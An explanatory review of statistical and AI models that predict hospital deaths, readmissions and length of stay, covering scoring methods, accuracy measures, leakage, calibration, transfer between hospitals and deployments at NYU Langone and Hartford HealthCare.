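# Predicting Death, Readmission and Length of Stay in Hospitals: Uses, Safety and Fairness

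## What the three predictions are and how they are judged

Hospitals use statistical and AI models to predict patient outcomes. Three common predictions are whether a patient will die in the hospital, whether a discharged patient will be readmitted within 30 days, and how long a stay will last. The models range from point scores that a nurse can add up on paper to machine-learning systems that recalculate every patient's risk each morning. Staff use the results to plan beds, arrange discharges and choose patients for follow-up care or an emergency review. Insurers use similar predictions when deciding what care to cover, and some crisis plans use survival estimates to allocate ventilators.

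Even an accurate prediction doesn't determine what should be done about it. In *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a model from a Taiwanese hospital that ranks patients at discharge by their risk of readmission. They warn that such a model can find patients with a high probability of readmission "without identifying which intervention, if any, will reduce that probability." A phone call may not help a high-risk patient, for example, while a moderate-risk patient may only need help with prescriptions.

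### Three outcomes and their complications

In-hospital mortality means death before discharge from the index admission, the hospital stay from which staff make the prediction. A 30-day readmission is an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of discharge from that stay, though some researchers also count planned returns. Length of stay is the time from admission to discharge, usually measured in days.

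Different people need these forecasts at different times. Within hours of a patient's arrival, a ward team wants to know the risk of death, and it wants an update as the patient's condition changes. Bed managers, who match incoming patients to free beds, want a length-of-stay estimate at admission and an updated one each morning. Readmission scores are mostly for the discharge nurses and case managers who organize care after the patient leaves, so hospitals tend to calculate them at the end of the stay. To judge how many days to pay for, an insurer may forecast how long a patient will need care.

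Death complicates the other two outcomes. A patient who dies on the second day has a short stay, and a patient who dies in the hospital cannot be readmitted, so a hospital that lost more patients could look better on both measures. Researchers usually drop in-hospital deaths before they build a readmission model, as Po and colleagues did with 964 of their 41,935 hospital stays. But patients can also die after discharge without being readmitted. In the Taiwanese data, 233 patients died within 30 days of discharge, and 128 of them had no recorded readmission before dying. The main analysis put those 128 in the same category as people who recovered at home, though the results barely changed when the team removed the deaths or counted them as bad outcomes. van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues (2010), in *Derivation and validation of an index to predict early death*, avoided the problem by predicting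 a combined outcome, death or unplanned readmission.

Most hospital stays are short, but a few are very long. In the Taiwanese study, half the patients left within 5 days, while the longest 1% of stays lasted 54 days or more. These long stays raise the average and can distort a model that predicts the exact number of days, so developers often compress them mathematically or predict only whether a stay will exceed some cutoff. Patients who are medically ready to leave may also have to wait for transport, for a relative to get home, or for a nursing-home place. The record of a ten-day stay looks much the same whether the patient spent the last four days being treated for pneumonia or waiting for someone to be home.

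The main difficulty with readmissions is that many would have happened anyway. Donzé, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *International Validity of the "HOSPITAL" Score to Predict 30-day Potentially Avoidable Readmissions*, studied 117,065 discharges from nine hospitals in four countries. About 15% led to a readmission within 30 days, but only 9.7% led to one that an algorithm classed as potentially avoidable. The algorithm excluded foreseeable readmissions, such as those for chemotherapy or childbirth, and readmissions for a problem in a part of the body that had been healthy during the first stay. It counted complications of treatment, such as a catheter infection, as potentially avoidable. Donzé and colleagues concede that this classification is imprecise and that experts disagree about how many readmissions are preventable. The disagreement has financial implications because Medicare,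 the US public insurer for older people, penalizes hospitals for excess readmissions.

Even the number of readmissions is easy to get wrong. Most hospitals can see only readmissions to their own wards, so they count a patient who is readmitted elsewhere as not readmitted. To avoid this, van Walraven and colleagues telephoned patients or their relatives a month after discharge. Po and colleagues first reported a readmission rate of 9.7%, then found that the field they had used covered only days 15 to 30 and that the full 30-day rate was 20.8%.

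### From health records to a risk score

Developers usually start with the electronic health record, the hospital's digital file on a patient. They take several years of past stays, mark whether the outcome occurred in each case, and fit a formula that links the outcome to information on file at the time of prediction. They then test the formula on patients whose data were not used to fit it.

van Walraven and colleagues worked in this way when they made LACE, one of the best-known readmission scores. They collected 48 variables on 4,812 patients from 11 hospitals in Ontario and fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, on a random half of them. Variables that added too little dropped out one by one until four remained: length of stay, acuity (whether the admission was an emergency), comorbidity (other serious illnesses) and emergency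 department visits.

To turn the regression into points, the team divided each coefficient by the smallest one and rounded to a whole number. Comorbidity had the smallest, with an odds ratio of 1.21 per unit, so one LACE point multiplies the odds of death or readmission by about 1.21. An emergency admission had an odds ratio of 1.84. Since 1.21 multiplied by itself three times is about 1.8, it earns 3 points. The total converts back into a probability through the formula

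probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × score)),

where *a* and *b* come from the regression. The result runs from 2.0% for a score of 0 to 43.7% for a score of 19.

Donzé and colleagues tested an alternative, the HOSPITAL score, whose name is an acronym of its inputs. These include blood tests and earlier admissions. The score predicts only potentially avoidable readmissions.

| Score | Item | Points |
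|---|---|---|
| LACE (0–19) | Length of stay | Under 1 day 0; 1, 2 or 3 days 1, 2 or 3; 4–6 days 4; 7–13 days 5; 14 days or more 7 |
| | Acute (emergency) admission | 3 |
| | Comorbidity, on the Charlson index of serious illnesses | 0 to 3 as scored; 4 or more counts 5 |
| | Emergency department visits in the previous 6 months | 1 per visit, up to 4 |
| HOSPITAL (0–13) | Hemoglobin below 12 g/dL at discharge | 1 |
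| | Discharge from an oncology service | 2 |
| | Sodium below 135 mmol/L at discharge | 1 |
| | Any coded procedure during the stay | 1 |
| | Index admission type: urgent | 1 |
| | Admissions in the previous year | 0–1: 0; 2–5: 2; more than 5: 5 |
| | Length of stay of 5 days or more | 2 |

An invented patient with heart failure was admitted as an emergency, had a CT scan and went home after five days with normal blood results. She had visited the emergency department twice in the previous six months and had one earlier admission. LACE gives her 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11 points, an expected risk of 14.4%. She counts as high risk at a cutoff of 10, which several hospitals have used. The HOSPITAL score gives her 2 points for the length of stay, 1 for the urgent admission and 1 for the scan. Her total of 4 puts her in the low-risk group, in which 5.8% of patients had a potentially avoidable readmission.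 The scores predict different outcomes, so these results do not contradict each other, but a case manager who saw only her LACE score would treat her differently from one who saw only her HOSPITAL score.

Neither score can be completed until the patient is about to leave, because both include length of stay. *The Early HOSPITAL Score to Predict 30-Day Readmission Soon After Hospitalization* describes a later variant that uses hemoglobin and sodium values from the first 24 hours so that staff can start planning sooner.

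Newer models replace the points with decision trees. A tree splits patients by a series of yes-or-no questions (older than 80? in the hospital for more than a week?) and assigns a risk to each final group. A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Boosting builds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the previous ones. Both methods can pick up combinations that a points score misses, such as a lab value that matters only in older patients.

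More complex models often predict only slightly better than logistic regression. Po and colleagues gave the same five inputs (age, sex, length of stay, diagnosis group and discharge destination) to a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model, and the three ranked patients almost equally well.

A model then has to run on live data, which are patchier than archived records. *Clinical Analytics Prediction Engine (CAPE)* (Shah, Konchak and colleagues, 2020) describes how NorthShore University HealthSystem, a four-hospital group in Illinois, put its own mortality and readmission models into its electronic health record. The team fitted logistic regressions to data from 2012 patients and tested them on patients from later years. It then loaded the formulas into the record system and scored 11,807 new patients in real time. Some variables were not yet available when the scores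 were calculated, so the team found substitutes and readjusted the formulas. Where a lab result was missing, the live system entered a zero.

### Ranking, calibration and the two kinds of error

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients and 150 of them return within 30 days. A readmission score flags 200 of the 1,000 for extra follow-up, and 60 of those 200 return.

| | Returned | Did not return | Total |
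|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 90 | 710 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The score was right about 30% of the patients it flagged. It missed 90 of the 150 patients who returned, a false negative rate of 60%, and flagged 140 of the 850 who stayed well, a false positive rate of 16%. Simple accuracy obscures these errors. The score classified 770 patients correctly, or 77%, but flagging nobody would have been correct for 850, or 85%.

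The threshold is the score above which the hospital flags a patient, and changing it reduces one type of error but increases the other. If the hospital lowered it to flag 400 patients, it might catch 95 of the patients who return instead of 60. The false negative rate would fall to 37%, but 305 patients who would not have returned would get a call, and staff would have twice as many calls to make. The right threshold depends on what a call costs and how much good it does, so no statistic can determine it. Errors can also be more common in some groups of patients than in others, and researchers have examined both LACE and the HOSPITAL score for racial and income bias in Maryland and Florida.

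The AUROC, called the C statistic in older papers, measures how well a score ranks patients across all possible thresholds. Pairing each of the 150 returners with each of the 850 others gives 127,500 pairs, and the AUROC is the share in which the returner has the higher score. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. LACE reached 0.684 when van Walraven and colleagues applied it to a million Ontario discharges, so it ranked nearly a third of such pairs wrongly.

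Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates, and it is separate from how well a model ranks patients. Of the 200 flagged patients, 60 returned, so an average predicted risk of 30% would match the outcome. Halving every patient's predicted risk would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but the average prediction for this group would then be 15%, which is far too low. This matters when staff act on the probability itself, for instance by arranging a home visit for anyone above 25%. The HOSPITAL score was well calibrated. Its three risk groups originally corresponded to risks of about 5%, 10% and 20%, and Donzé and colleagues observed rates of 5.8%, 11.9% and 22.8%.

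The 1,000 patients are imaginary, but their numbers are close to real ones. *Applicability of a previously validated readmission predictive index in medical patients* reports results for a LACE threshold of 10 among 127,550 patients in Singapore. The threshold flagged 16% of them. Of the flagged patients, 18.4% had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, compared with 4.9% of the rest. The unflagged group still produced about 59% of all the readmissions because it was so much larger.

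The same threshold can be much less useful at another hospital. Robinson and Hudali (2017), in *The HOSPITAL score and LACE index as predictors of 30 day readmission*, applied both scores to 432 discharges from a hospital in Springfield, Illinois. All the patients had been admitted as emergencies, and they had far more chronic illness than the Ontario patients. Most scored 10 or more on LACE whether or not they were later readmitted, so the threshold barely distinguished between the two groups. The AUROC was 0.58 for LACE and 0.75 for the HOSPITAL score. Both figures are imprecise because only 35 of the discharges led to a readmission, and Robinson and Hudali note that a much larger comparison among Medicare patients found no significant difference between the two scores.

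### How accurate recent models are

The highest figures in the table below come from a Norwegian university hospital, where Bopche, Gustad and colleagues trained tree-based models on patients' past records (*In-hospital Mortality, Readmission, and Prolonged Length of Stay Risk Prediction*, 2024).

| Outcome | Model and setting | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | Shah and colleagues, past records | 0.91 |
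| | The same model live, at discharge | 0.89 |
| | The same model live, 4 hours after arrival | 0.77 |
| Death within 30 days | Bopche and colleagues, at admission | 0.95 |
| | The same project, at discharge | 0.96 |
| Death or unplanned readmission | LACE, van Walraven and colleagues | 0.68 |
| Potentially avoidable readmission | HOSPITAL score, Donzé and colleagues | 0.72 |
| Any readmission to the same hospital or group | Shah and colleagues, live, at discharge | 0.71 |
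| | Po and colleagues, all patients | 0.82 |
| | The same project, without planned admissions or discharges | 0.73 |
| Readmission | Bopche and colleagues | 0.82 |
| Prolonged stay | Bopche and colleagues | 0.98 |

Death is easier to predict than readmission. In the original Ontario patients, for example, the same four LACE inputs gave an AUROC of 0.79 for early death and 0.68 for unplanned readmission. A likely reason is that approaching death shows up in diagnoses and lab results, while a return to the hospital also depends on what happens at home.

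A high AUROC for a rare outcome still leaves many false alarms. About 19 in every 1,000 patients in Shah and colleagues' training data died in the hospital. The team labeled the top 10% of scores as high risk, which is 100 in every 1,000 patients. Even if all 19 deaths were among those 100 patients, 81 of the 100 flags would be false.

The mortality model's drop from 0.91 to 0.77 is probably the most useful result in the table for anyone buying such a system. Many of the diagnoses the model relied on were not yet in the record four hours after arrival. Bopche and colleagues list diagnosis and procedure codes among their strongest predictors, and hospitals often finish that coding only after the patient has left, so their figures might also fall in live use. Calibration can also worsen. Shah and colleagues called their calibration satisfactory, although their statistical test gave a result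 (p < 0.001 for readmission) that normally indicates a mismatch between predicted and observed risk. With almost 12,000 patients, even a small mismatch can produce such a result.

In Taiwan, Po and colleagues trained a random forest to predict readmission using discharges from 2017 and tested it on 21,081 discharges from 2018. The model was well calibrated overall, with an average predicted risk of 21.8% against an observed rate of 20.7%. Observed rates ranged widely around that average, from 6.5% in the lowest of four risk tiers to 81.1% in the highest. The hospital's existing rule for flagging high-risk patients had an AUROC of 0.527, barely better than chance.

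But much of the model's performance came from a single category of stay, "planned admission or discharge," in which 74% of patients came back within 30 days. Many of those returns may have been scheduled appointments, which staff could foresee without a model. When the team removed that category and refitted the model, the AUROC fell from 0.816 to 0.726, about the same as other readmission models since the HOSPITAL score. The original model's AUROC was only 0.539 for patients going to a care facility. The model has not yet guided anyone's care, and Po and colleagues want to run it in the background before any clinician sees its output.

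### How many hospitals use and check these models

Most American hospitals now use predictive models. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed answers from 2,203 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2025 technology survey. They estimate that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI, a category that includes older statistical scores as well as machine learning. On a separate question, 70% used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, 59% to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up (the questionnaire's example was readmission risk), and 53% for scheduling. The survey had no separate items for death or length of stay, so we can't tell from it how many hospitals predict each outcome.

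In the 2024 survey, 71% of hospitals had predictive AI, but that figure covered only tools integrated with the electronic health record and left out hospitals that answered "don't know," so the two numbers do not show a decline. Other things being equal, hospitals in multi-hospital systems were 24 percentage points more likely than independent ones to have predictive AI, and small, mostly rural "critical access" hospitals were 8 points less likely than others.

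Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from their electronic health record supplier. A purchased model may have learned from patients unlike the hospital's own, and LACE's poor performance in Springfield is a reason to test it locally first. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that 70.7% of hospitals using such models in 2024 had evaluated all or most of them for accuracy, up from 62.6% a year earlier, and 56.9% had done so for bias, up from 45%. It also found that 58.1% evaluated or monitored their models after putting them into use. Hospitals reported this themselves, typically through the chief information officer, and the figures don't show what the checks found or whether anyone changed a model as a result.

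## One language model for all three predictions at NYU Langone

Scores such as LACE need their inputs as separate fields, so a hospital has to find, clean and link those fields before it can calculate a score. To avoid this work, researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York system with four hospitals, trained a language model to make predictions from doctors' notes alone, since the notes already summarize a patient's history, test results and condition. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the model, NYUTron, in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*. It predicts in-hospital mortality, 30-day readmission and length of stay, as well as insurance denials and a patient's burden of chronic illness.

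### How NYUTron works

The team trained the model in two stages. The first used 7.25 million notes about 387,144 patients, written between 2011 and 2020. Software hid 15% of the words and word fragments, and the model learned to fill them in, which taught it the patterns of medical language without anyone having to label the notes. The model has 109 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small for a language model.

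In the second stage, called fine-tuning, the team replaced the model's gap-filling part with one that outputs a probability, then trained a separate version for each outcome on notes from past patients. The mortality and length-of-stay versions used 469,162 notes that doctors wrote at admission. The readmission version used 506,740 discharge notes. NYUTron could process only the first 512 words or word fragments of a note, so the team cut off the rest.

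The main test used notes from June to December 2021, after the training period. For comparison, the team trained boosted-tree models on the kinds of inputs that older scores use.

| Prediction | Time of prediction | NYUTron's AUROC | Gain over boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | Admission | 0.949 | 7.4 points |
| Readmission within 30 days | Discharge | 0.799 | 5.4 points |
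| Length of stay (0–2, 3, 4–5 or more than 5 days) | Admission | 0.787 | 12.3 points |

NYUTron's gain for mortality may be partly due to a weak baseline. The boosted trees used inputs from two intensive-care scores, but the team could not obtain several important ones, including level of consciousness, urine output and whether the patient was on a ventilator. The readmission comparison is fairer because the trees had all four LACE inputs. NYUTron and the LACE-based model performed about equally well with 1,000 training examples or fewer, and NYUTron did better only with more data.

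The team also compared NYUTron with six physicians, who read 20 discharge summaries and predicted which patients would return. Eleven had returned. NYUTron identified nine of them, and the median physician identified about half. Each wrongly flagged one of the nine patients who had not returned. This is weak evidence that the model beats doctors, because the difference was three or four patients and five of the six physicians were neurosurgeons or neurosurgery residents, who may not be the best judges of general medical patients.

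### The live test

From January to April 2022, NYUTron scored discharge notes as doctors signed them. Patients were readmitted within 30 days after 3,271 (11%) of the 29,286 discharges, and the model had flagged 82% of these cases. Its AUROC on this live data was 0.787, close to the earlier result.

But only 20.6% of the model's flags were correct. That means it flagged about 13,000 discharges, or 45% of the total, including roughly 40% of the patients who did not return. The false positive rate in the comparison with physicians was 11%, but that was based on nine patients, far too few to estimate it.

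Six physicians then reviewed 100 of the readmissions that NYUTron had correctly predicted. They classed 61 as unplanned and 27 as preventable. If those 100 cases are typical, only about one in 18 of the model's flags identified a preventable readmission. The model also gave planned readmissions an average probability of 82%, compared with 32% for unplanned ones. The Taiwanese model had a similar weakness, since much of its accuracy came from planned admissions and discharges.

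The trial had no comparison group and tested no intervention, so it could not show whether the predictions helped patients. It covered only readmission, and the *Nature* paper reports no live test of the mortality or length-of-stay versions. The team called for randomized trials of interventions tied to each prediction. The hospitals did not wait for such trials. NYU Langone Health's *Creating foundational AI models for the health system* described NYUTron as already in use there soon after the *Nature* paper came out.

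### What newer models achieve

NYUTron is now an old model, but its results have been hard to beat. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, introduced Lang1, a family of models with up to 7 billion parameters trained on NYU records and internet text. After fine-tuning for each task, the 1-billion-parameter version had an AUROC of 0.96 for mortality, 0.77 for readmission and 0.77 for length of stay. Lang1 and NYUTron were tested on different patients, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign of a large improvement.

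The group also tested general models without fine-tuning, including GPT-4o and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. The best scored 0.942 for mortality, but none exceeded 0.717 on the other four tasks, which included readmission and length of stay. Before fine-tuning, Lang1 was close to guessing on all three predictions, so training on medical language was not enough without examples of what had happened to similar patients. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

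Untuned language models had done much worse a year earlier. *ClinicalBench* (2024) compared them with conventional methods using the F1 score, which combines the share of actual cases a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. For predicting deaths in one dataset, boosted trees scored 64 out of 100 and the best language model scored 43. For length of stay, the best conventional model scored 71 and the best language model scored 33.

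By October 2026 a model small enough to run on a laptop could match conventional methods at predicting death. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, adapted a 9-billion-parameter model to medical notes but gave it no labeled examples of the outcomes. It outputs a probability directly instead of writing an answer. Using data from the first 24 hours of a stay, it predicted death in the hospital with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.902 for boosted trees trained on the task. It was about as good as the trained models at predicting readmission. However, the notes used to adapt it came from the same Boston hospital as the test patients, so it might do worse elsewhere.

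MedJev's probabilities were also badly calibrated. Its predicted risks of death differed from the observed rates by 29 percentage points on average. Since only about 2% of patients in that hospital's data died during their stay, the predictions must have been far too high. A doctor could use them to decide whom to see first, but not to tell a family how likely a patient was to survive.

Other models learn from the sequence of events in health records and simulate how a patient's record might continue. The share of simulations that end in death looks like an estimate of the patient's risk, but Stanford HAI's *Why zero shot clinical predictions are risky* warns that treating it as a reliable forecast could lead doctors to overtreat low-risk patients or miss high-risk ones.

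### Why researchers keep predicting these outcomes

Death, readmission and length of stay have become standard tests for medical AI partly because hospital records already contain the outcomes. At NYU, a patient counted as having died if the discharge field read "expired," and as readmitted if a new admission note appeared within 30 days. Length of stay can be calculated from the admission and discharge dates. A program can label hundreds of thousands of stays this way without a doctor reviewing them. Judging whether a readmission was preventable takes much longer, which is why the NYU panel reviewed only 100 cases.

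Most researchers cannot get a hospital's private records, so many use MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. This free dataset contains records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with names removed and dates shifted. Researchers must complete training and sign a data agreement to use it. Version 2.2 of MIMIC-IV, which several recent studies use, covers patients who came through the emergency department or intensive care between 2008 and 2019. Thousands of studies have used MIMIC, according to *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

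The basic method has changed little. *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets* (2017) labeled a stay as a death if the record contained a time of death. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) still uses MIMIC to predict mortality at admission and 30-day readmission at discharge.

But tasks with the same name can differ. *LLM4EHR* (2026) predicts in-hospital death only for patients who have spent at least 48 hours in intensive care. In *ReMedi* (2026), "mortality" means death during the patient's next hospital visit, and "readmission" means a return within 15 days. Its readmission sample also contains equal numbers of patients who did and did not return, unlike the patients on a normal ward. Two models' scores are comparable only if the models did the same prediction task on the same kinds of patients.

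Labels that are easy to obtain can also be incomplete. *Electronic Health Records* (2025) points out that hospital mortality data may miss people who die after going home. If a hospital often sends dying patients home, a model trained on its records will learn to classify such patients as survivors.

### Inputs from after the prediction

A model can score well because its inputs include information nobody had at the time of the prediction. Researchers call this leakage. A common source is the diagnosis codes hospitals use for billing, which are often finished only after the patient has left. Ramadan and colleagues give the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. On the first day, staff know only about the pain. In the archived record, all the diagnoses appear together, with no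 record of when each was made.

Ramadan and colleagues trained three simple models on MIMIC-IV using only diagnosis codes, with no vital signs, lab results or medications. The models' AUROCs for in-hospital mortality ranged from 0.971 to 0.976, higher than NYUTron's 0.949. Some of the strongest predictors were the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, but predicting death is useless once a patient has been declared brain-dead.

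One of the models also gave weight to the code for a minor scratch on the eye. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff may be more likely to document such small problems when a patient is stable, so the code could be a sign that nothing worse was happening.

They then reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC, starting with those with the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome during the same stay, 37 (40%) used diagnosis codes from that stay as inputs, which MIMIC's documentation warns against. They did not measure how far each model's accuracy would fall without the codes, and in some cases the drop might be small. The review also doesn't show how common the problem is in private hospital data, though they suspect it is at least as common there.

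Other inputs leak too. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its mortality model used the total length of the intensive-care stay, which nobody knows until the stay ends. The paper removes that input and replaces the earlier published results. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) warns about orders for comfort care and decisions to withdraw treatment, which often come shortly before death. AI agents that build prediction models can make the same mistakes, and *LeakBench* (2026) tests whether they do.

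Ramadan and colleagues recommend setting the time of prediction first, then checking when each input entered the record system. Codes from earlier stays are usually safe to use, but "present on admission" flags are not, because coders also add those after discharge. NYUTron's mortality version was less exposed to this problem because it used only the admission note.

Even without leakage, outcomes are easier to predict late in a stay than early. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* measured its main mortality results over the last 48 hours of each stay. Accuracy was substantially lower over the whole stay, which includes earlier predictions that would have given staff more time to act.

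### Patients who get worse

A model may rank archived patients well but fail to flag a patient whose condition becomes dangerous. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested this with artificial patients made from the records of real MIMIC patients who had survived and had healthy vital signs for 48 hours. They changed one or more of those signs to dangerous values and checked whether the predicted risk of death rose above the model's alert threshold.

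The models tested included a logistic regression and two versions of an LSTM, a neural network designed for measurements that change over time. The table shows how often each one detected the danger.

| Artificial patients | Logistic regression | Standard LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dangerous vital sign | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several dangerous vital signs | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
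| Gradual deterioration | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Pias and colleagues report that the models missed 66% of the simulated injuries across the mortality tests. When body temperature fell below 34°C, the channel-wise LSTM's predicted risk of death rose to 8% at most, well below its alert threshold of 22%. When six vital signs were dangerously high at once, the logistic regression gave every patient a lower predicted risk than the healthy person whose record the team had altered.

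The logistic regression failed partly because of its mathematical form. If it learns that risk rises as blood pressure falls, it must also assign low risk to very high blood pressure, unless its developers add a term for both extremes. The neural networks can learn more complicated patterns, but their training data included few patients with extreme values. Giving deaths more weight in training helped little. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, responded better but still missed very slow breathing and very high temperatures.

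These percentages don't estimate how many real patients a hospital would miss, because most of the 177,507 artificial patients came from five real records, and doctors reviewed only 18 of them. The team labeled the rest as deaths using rules about dangerous vital signs, although many real patients with such readings survive. A person with one extreme reading and otherwise perfect health for two days is also unusual. The team made the 12 deteriorating patients deliberately difficult by using the standard LSTM's errors to create them. Still, a mortality model that barely reacts to severe hypothermia is unsafe to use as an alarm, and an ordinary test on archived patients may not expose the problem.

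### Moving to another hospital

A language model can lose accuracy at a new hospital, as LACE did in Springfield, and doctors there may also write their notes differently. Jiang and colleagues found this even within NYU Langone. At both the Manhattan and Brooklyn hospitals, a readmission model fine-tuned on local notes outperformed one fine-tuned at the other site.

Lang1's AUROC for readmission was 0.77 in New York but 0.664 on Boston patients from an older version of MIMIC. When the Lang1 team fine-tuned the model on Boston data instead, it reached only 0.677. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the Boston task itself rather than from the move, perhaps because outcomes for intensive-care patients are harder to predict or because there were fewer examples to learn from. To measure how much accuracy a model has lost in a transfer, a hospital needs to compare it with one trained locally,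 as well as with the score in the original paper.

*Real-time machine learning model to predict short-term mortality in critically ill patients* describes a model that was trained at a single center and performed only slightly worse when tested internationally.

A model that still ranks patients correctly may give the wrong probabilities at a new site. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability*, mortality models adapted to local data ranked patients well, but their risk estimates were systematically off. Lee and colleagues corrected MedJev's probabilities with a two-number adjustment based on only 50 to 200 local patients, which cut the average error for mortality from 29 percentage points to less than one. The adjustment leaves the order of the patients unchanged, so it cannot fix poor ranking.

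## Daily discharge forecasts at Hartford HealthCare

NYU Langone's live trial measured how accurately NYUTron predicted readmissions, but not whether the predictions changed anything for patients. Hartford HealthCare, which runs seven hospitals in Connecticut, gave its staff daily forecasts of when patients would leave and measured whether stays became shorter. It reported the results in a 2023 preprint, *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network*, and a later journal article, *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at Hartford HealthCare*.

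### What staff see each morning

Each morning, software extracts new data from the hospitals' records and recalculates every inpatient's chances of being discharged within 24 and 48 hours, being transferred to intensive care within the same periods, and dying before discharge. It also estimates where each patient is likely to go after discharge. A case manager who knows that a patient will probably need a nursing home can start looking for a place before the patient is well enough to leave.

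The models are boosted trees, the method that NYU used as its baseline. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.757 to 0.925 on patients outside the training data, and the journal article describes all the models as well calibrated. A display shows green and red alerts for patients whose probabilities cross set thresholds. More than 200 doctors, nurses and case managers use the tool in their daily review of patients.

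*Health system slashes LOS with Epic-linked AI predictive analytics* (Siwicki, 2026) describes how staff from several professions review the patients on a unit and look for anything holding up a discharge. The physician then sets an expected discharge date. The team compares that date with the model's forecast and discusses any mismatch.

Suppose a physician expects a patient to leave on Friday, but the model gives the patient a 75% chance of leaving by Wednesday. The forecast is useful if the team discovers that she is only waiting for a heart scan, which the hospital could do today. But the physician may explain that the patient lives alone and can't yet climb the stairs to her apartment, which may not be in the data. In that case, the team should ignore the forecast.

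The tool began as a separate program, but doctors asked for something more convenient, so Hartford built it into Epic, its electronic health record system. Nearly every medical patient now has a forecast within 24 hours of admission. Daniel Kombert, a physician and executive at Hartford, told Siwicki that less experienced doctors may be more cautious about sending patients home. He also pointed out that unnecessary days in the hospital expose patients to infections, falls and loss of strength, so a shorter stay can benefit patients as well as save money.

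### Combining the model with the doctor

According to the journal article, combining the 48-hour forecasts with doctors' predictions allowed 10% to 28.7% more discharges and reduced readmissions within 7 and 30 days. Combining the two makes sense because doctors know things that aren't in the record, and a model updates its estimate for every patient daily.

But the readmission comparison used data from January to April 2022, before the launch, so the doctors had not yet acted on the forecasts. Patients whom both the doctor and the model expected to leave may have been the healthiest, and would then have had fewer readmissions anyway. The comparison also doesn't show what would have happened to a patient who stayed until Friday if the hospital had discharged her on Wednesday.

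### Did the tool shorten stays?

The preprint reports that the average stay fell by 0.67 days after staff adopted the tool. The journal version gives 0.63 days, or about 15 hours.

The preprint's estimate comes from a difference-in-differences analysis, which compared 15 hospital units using the tool with 12 comparison units. If, for example, the average stay fell from 6.0 to 5.2 days in units with the tool and from 6.1 to 5.9 days in the others, the tool's estimated effect would be the first group's 0.8-day drop minus the second group's 0.2-day drop, or 0.6 days. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected length of stay equally in both groups, such as a mild flu season.

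The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. This may not hold if the units that started first had keener managers or made other improvements at the same time. Siwicki reports that Hartford also introduced standardized daily reviews, had physicians set discharge dates, and assigned doctors mainly to one unit where possible. If these changes reached the 15 units along with the tool, the tool's estimated effect would include their benefits.

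Kombert credits the whole package, including the tool, with cutting Hartford's overall length of stay by around 5%. The study's reduction of 0.63 days would be 5% of a 12.6-day stay, which is much longer than most hospital stays, so the benefit across the system looks smaller than the benefit in the study. But the two figures cover different groups of patients, and the 5% comes from a simple comparison with the period before the tool.

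The journal article attributes the shorter stays to doctors starting the administrative discharge process earlier. That would be reassuring, because staff can arrange transport and prescriptions while treatment continues, which shortens the wait to leave without shortening treatment. But the average length of stay can't confirm this explanation.

A hospital needs to follow patients after they leave to find out whether shorter stays harmed them. Neither paper's abstract gives figures for readmissions or deaths after the launch.

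The projected financial benefit also differs between the versions, from $55 million to $72 million a year in the preprint and from $52 million to $67 million in the journal article. Both ends of the range fell by about the same proportion as the number of days saved, so the estimate was probably calculated from those days. Freeing a bed earlier brings in more revenue only if another patient fills it. Hartford also has a commercial interest in the results, because it and the MIT mathematician Dimitris Bertsimas created Holistic Hospital Operations, the company that built the tool.

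### How doctors' estimates compare with a model's

Hartford's daily review depends on both the physician's expected discharge date and the model's forecast. An Oxford study, *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay* (Wei, Gay and colleagues, 2025), shows how accurate such physicians' dates can be. It used three years of records from four English teaching hospitals, covering 37,574 planned ("elective") admissions and 154,849 emergency ones. The researchers trained their models on the first two years and tested them on the third. At noon each day, the models estimated every patient's risk of dying in the hospital and which of four ranges the rest of the stay would fall into.

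| Outcome | Elective admissions, AUROC | Emergency admissions, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 0.917 | 0.924 |
| Remaining length of stay | 0.833 | 0.716 |

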